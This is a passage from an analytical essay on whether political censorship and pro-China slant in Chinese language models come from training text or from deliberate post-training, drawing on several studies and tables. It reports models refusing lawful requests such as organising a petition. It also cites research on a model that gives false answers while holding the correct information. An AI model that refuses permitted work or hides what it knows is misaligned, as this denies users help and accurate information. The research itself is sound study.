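|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 36% | 26% | 10 points |
| American models | 1% | 0% | 1 point |
| Origin gap | 35 points | 26 points | 9 points |

The bottom right cell is the difference between the gaps, which is the same in either direction:

10 − 1 = 35 − 26 = 9 points.

Switching to Chinese raises refusals more in Chinese models than in American ones. The argument, however, is based on two other gaps. A Chinese model's refusal rate differs by 10 points between the two languages, and it differs from an American model's by 35 points.

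This result depends on counting refusals. The American models refused almost nothing in Chinese, so they could not have refused much less in English. Counting refusals also misses the slant in GPT-3.5's answers. GPT-3.5 refused none of the questions in Chinese, yet Waight's judges found its Chinese answers more favorable three times out of four.

The same table can be made for slant using Lim and Röttger's writing tasks, this time with published results in every cell. Each figure is the percentage of texts favorable to China minus the percentage critical of it, averaged over two models from each country.

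| Slant | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | +25.7 | −16.2 | 41.9 points |
| American models | +1.4 | −25.0 | 26.4 points |
| Origin gap | 24.3 points | 8.8 points | 15.5 points |

Here both language gaps are wider than both origin gaps, the reverse of what Pan and Xu found. By their reasoning, this would make training text the main cause. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that refusals and slant have different mixtures of causes, so conclusions drawn from refusals may not hold for slant.

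### Why English prompts don't isolate the training text

Asking in English does not remove the influence of Chinese text, because some of what a model learns in Chinese spreads into its English answers. Suppose Chinese text raises refusals by *D* points in Chinese, and a share *s* of that effect carries over into English. The language gap is then

*D* − *sD* = (1 − *s*)*D*.

If half of training text's effect on Chinese answers carries over to English, a language gap of 10 points reflects an effect of 20 points in Chinese. For training text to explain the whole origin gap in the refusal table, 26/35 of the effect, or 74%, would have to carry over. That share is high, given that the state-scripted news in the Llama 2 experiment changed English answers much less than Chinese ones. Training text is unlikely to explain the whole origin gap, but it could explain more of it than the language gap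 suggests.

The calculation also assumes that post-training affects both languages equally. If a company did most of its political post-training in Chinese, part of the language gap would come from tuning. The effect of the text could therefore be larger or smaller than the language gap.

To check that a subject was less sensitive, Pan and Xu searched for it on Baidu, a censored search engine, and made sure that information was available. The less sensitive questions therefore cover subjects with Chinese text for a model to learn from. Many of the other 115 questions are about dissidents and protests, where censors have removed much of the text. Both deliberate tuning and missing text would produce more refusals on those subjects. Comparing the two sets of questions counts against general causes, such as weak technology, but it can't show whether tuning or missing text is responsible.

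Gaps in the training text can be counted as refusals. Pan and Xu searched short replies for phrases that included "I do not know" and "I do not have" as well as "sorry" and "I cannot". A model that had never read about the 2009 unrest in the city of Shishou, one of the subjects, might say it did not know and be counted as refusing. Missing text is a less likely explanation for refusals about famous events. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, including the Tiananmen protests, which English text covers extensively.

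### What ChatGLM can show

The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the three Chinese models released later. Refusal rates in American models changed little over the same period. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but the comparison depends on a single earlier model. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

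Differences between companies can be just as large. BaiChuan and Ernie Bot both came out after the rules, and their refusal rates differ by 28 points, while ChatGLM and Ernie Bot differ by 22.

Comparisons by country of origin can also depend on which models researchers choose. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* compared four Chinese and four American models on 58 harmful political requests and 58 nonpolitical ones of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider on the political requests. But about a quarter of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points.

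### Base models and their finished versions

A more direct test compares a base model with the chat model that the same company built from it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of open-weight models, three Western and four Chinese, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They described incidents between two countries and asked which had acted more justifiably. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They swapped the countries' roles and order, and also asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. The score for China is

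ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country),

so 0 is neutral and a positive score favors China.

In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, close to neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. It favored China most strongly against Japan, the United States and France, and only weakly against Indonesia. Alibaba's post-training must have produced or brought out most of this preference.

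The other Chinese models give much weaker support to the paper's title. Baichuan 2 and GLM 4 also moved towards China in post-training but ended near neutral, while Yi 1.5 moved slightly away. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction expected from their developer's country, but chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also accept that a base model may have a bias that their questions don't reveal.

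The results on language are more useful for explaining the language gap. The table shows how much each model's score for China rose when the questions were in Chinese instead of English.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Llama 3 | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Yi 1.5 | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| GLM 4 | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.32 | −0.47 |
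| Qwen 2.5 | +0.13 | −0.99 |

All seven base models favored China more in Chinese. Most of the shifts were small, but their consistency fits inherited slant, since these models should have had no post-training. The chat versions varied much more. Qwen's post-training made it strongly favorable to China in both languages, but less so in Chinese, so the post-training cannot explain why a Chinese answer would be more favorable.

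In all three Western models, the language gap was wider after post-training, possibly because Western companies do less post-training in Chinese. In English, post-training moved these models away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. If it moved a neutral base model with no language gap by −1.0 in English but only −0.4 in Chinese, the Chinese answers would end up 0.6 more favorable to China. So a language gap in an American model does not prove that the slant came from pretraining.

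This evidence is only suggestive. Across all seven pairs, the average change in the language gap was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral's figures are the least reliable because the model often chose neither country. Claude translated the questions into Chinese in the style of China's state news agency, so that wording may have prompted some of the official tone in the answers. Judging an invented border incident is also a different task from describing China's legislature.

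### Looking inside the two versions

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained the base version of a model to reproduce the chat version's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for subjects on which the two versions' activations still differed. The training should remove most differences caused by ordinary post-training, such as a polite style, but leave those caused by special treatment of a rare subject.

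Researchers tested 518 groups of prompts on many subjects. For Qwen2.5, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics differed most. For Llama 2, the same group differed less than ordinary prompts did. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore does not always produce the difference seen in Qwen. An older DeepSeek model gave a much weaker signal.

The method doesn't need a judge to decide whether an answer is slanted, but it can't show how the model treats the subject differently. The signal could come from a tendency to refuse or a tendency to praise the government. Haselhorst and colleagues say such a comparison cannot show whether a company installed the behavior on purpose.

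### When a slant appears and whether anyone wanted it

Comparing a model's base and chat versions shows whether a slant appeared in pretraining or in later tuning, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended the slant, which is also in dispute.

| | Through the training text | In post-training |
|---|---|---|
| The developer intended it | The company removes critical articles before pretraining | The company trains the model to refuse questions about Tiananmen |
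| The developer did not intend it | The company collects web pages that the state has already censored | The company trains mostly in English, so the Chinese answers change less |

A political slant can appear in post-training without a government rule requiring it, as it has on American politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on questions from an American election survey. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the chat versions' answers were about as consistent as those of strong partisans. Post-training had either introduced this slant or greatly amplified it.

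Mistral's French model is another example. In Bladon and Bent's incidents, it disfavored France in English (−1.46) but favored it in French (+0.45). Mistral may not have intended this. The people who write and rate sample answers can pass on their own outlook, and training a model to answer consistently can strengthen a lean that was barely visible in its base version.

### Requests that need no censored facts

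A model that refuses to describe a protest may have been trained to refuse, or it may lack information about the protest. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking for help with tasks that require no censored information. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, such as organizing a petition. The requests were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. The models included Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the older GPT-4o.

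| Refusals, English prompts | Activity in China | Activity in a foreign democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 62.1 points |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 22.9 points |

The Chinese models' refusals to help organize people, whatever the cause, look more like the result of a rule against collective action than a slant inherited from training text. Chinese censors are known to target collective action. A model that can plan a petition in Atlanta has the knowledge to plan one in Shanghai, so gaps in its training text can't easily explain why it refuses the Shanghai request. Averaged over all locations, the Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to organize people in support of the government. A model that had only absorbed the tone of state media should have helped with those.

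This is some of the best evidence for deliberate tuning, though it isn't conclusive. The American models also refused more often when the activity was in China, and they have no Chinese rules to follow. The extra effect in Chinese models is

62.1 − 22.9 = 39.2 points.

The paper leaves open whether that comes from companies' caution about the rules, from other safety training that affects political requests, or from training text. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the effect of setting the activity in China was about 42 points smaller. The reason is unclear, but one would not expect this if Chinese-language text were making the models cautious about China.

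### Refusals and falsehoods as evidence

Refusals are stronger evidence of post-training than slant is, but they don't show what it was for. Quelle and colleagues note that a model may decline to write a political post because it detects manipulation or because it avoids the subject. Their comparison with uncontroversial claims helps to separate these explanations. Ten of the 19 models they tested were nearly as willing to write posts critical of China as posts about uncontroversial facts, with a drop of less than 10 points.

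Slanted answers are even harder to attribute. A model can learn official wording from the web, but a company can also reward it for using that wording, and the Chinese testing standards give companies a reason to do so.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Qwen3 occasionally answered correctly on subjects about which it usually gave false information, such as the Uyghurs. They take this as evidence that the model was trained to suppress information it contained. The correct answers do show that the information is in the model. But a model trained on both official and critical accounts might also reproduce each of them some of the time, without anyone having trained it to suppress one.

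### Local and hosted versions

Running an open-weight model locally separates the effect of a service filter from that of training, but not post-training from pretraining.

The filter may explain little of the 36% refusal rate that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, even though they used hosted services. When Qiu and colleagues tested DeepSeek's interface, it returned an error message or a blank reply for only 1.9% of the sensitive topics. The filter would explain more if the service sometimes replaced an answer with a polite refusal, which would look as if it came from the model.

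A difference between local and hosted versions also doesn't prove that there is a filter. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek model. Companies often compress models by storing each parameter less precisely to make them cheaper to run. In tests in English and Chinese, the compressed version refused questions on ten groups of topics that the uncompressed version answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service used the compressed version.

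Compressing the model restored political refusals, although compression has no political purpose. The likely explanation is that Perplexity's retraining had only weakly suppressed what DeepSeek's training had taught, and rounding the model's weights undid some of that suppression. Someone who compared only the hosted service with the downloaded model might have wrongly attributed the refusals to a filter.

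### Filtered data and copied answers

Some cases combine inherited slant with deliberate choices. A Chinese regulator's report on a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, quoted by Pan and Xu, says that BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. If this removed political text before pretraining, the base model would already be slanted. Comparing the base and chat versions would then show that the slant came from pretraining, but not that it resulted from the company's decision. The report came out after the 2023 version of BaiChuan that Pan and Xu tested, so it can't explain that model's 60% refusal rate.

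Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher), also mixes inherited slant with deliberate tuning. If a company trained the teacher to praise the government, the student can learn that praise as ordinary training text. The slant is deliberate in the teacher, but the student's developer may not know about it.

How much censorship a distilled model inherits seems to vary. According to Ko, earlier research found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted in models distilled from it. But Casademunt and colleagues left a Llama model distilled from R1 out of their main tests because it gave far fewer false answers than R1. They suggest that the effect may have been limited because the original Llama model was not censored.

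Jiralerspong and Bricken found an internal feature for the Party's position in a small Qwen model retrained by DeepSeek. The same difficulty applies here, because the feature could have come from Alibaba's original training, from DeepSeek's answers, or from both.

### An experiment that changes both causes

The clearest way to separate inherited slant from deliberate tuning is to change each one while keeping the other fixed. Waight and colleagues varied only the training text, adding state-scripted news to Llama 2 and giving every version the same post-training. The reverse experiment would keep the pretraining text fixed and change the political examples in post-training.

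A full experiment would need four versions of one base model.

| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with political limits in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Chinese text | Version A | Version B |
| Added state-scripted text | Version C | Version D |

Researchers would ask all four models the same questions in both languages and measure refusals and slant separately. Comparing A with C would show the effect of the state text, and comparing A with B would show the effect of the tuning. If D, which has both, differed from A by more than the sum of these effects, the state text would be making the tuning more effective.

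Version B's English answers would be especially useful because they would show how far political limits taught only in Chinese carry over into English, which Pan and Xu's comparison can't show. If the limits hardly carry over, a Chinese model that refuses in English has probably had some political training in English too. If they carry over widely, its English refusals could come from training in Chinese alone.

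Such an experiment would show what each kind of training can do to a small model. To find out what Alibaba or DeepSeek did, researchers would also need the companies' training text and post-training examples.
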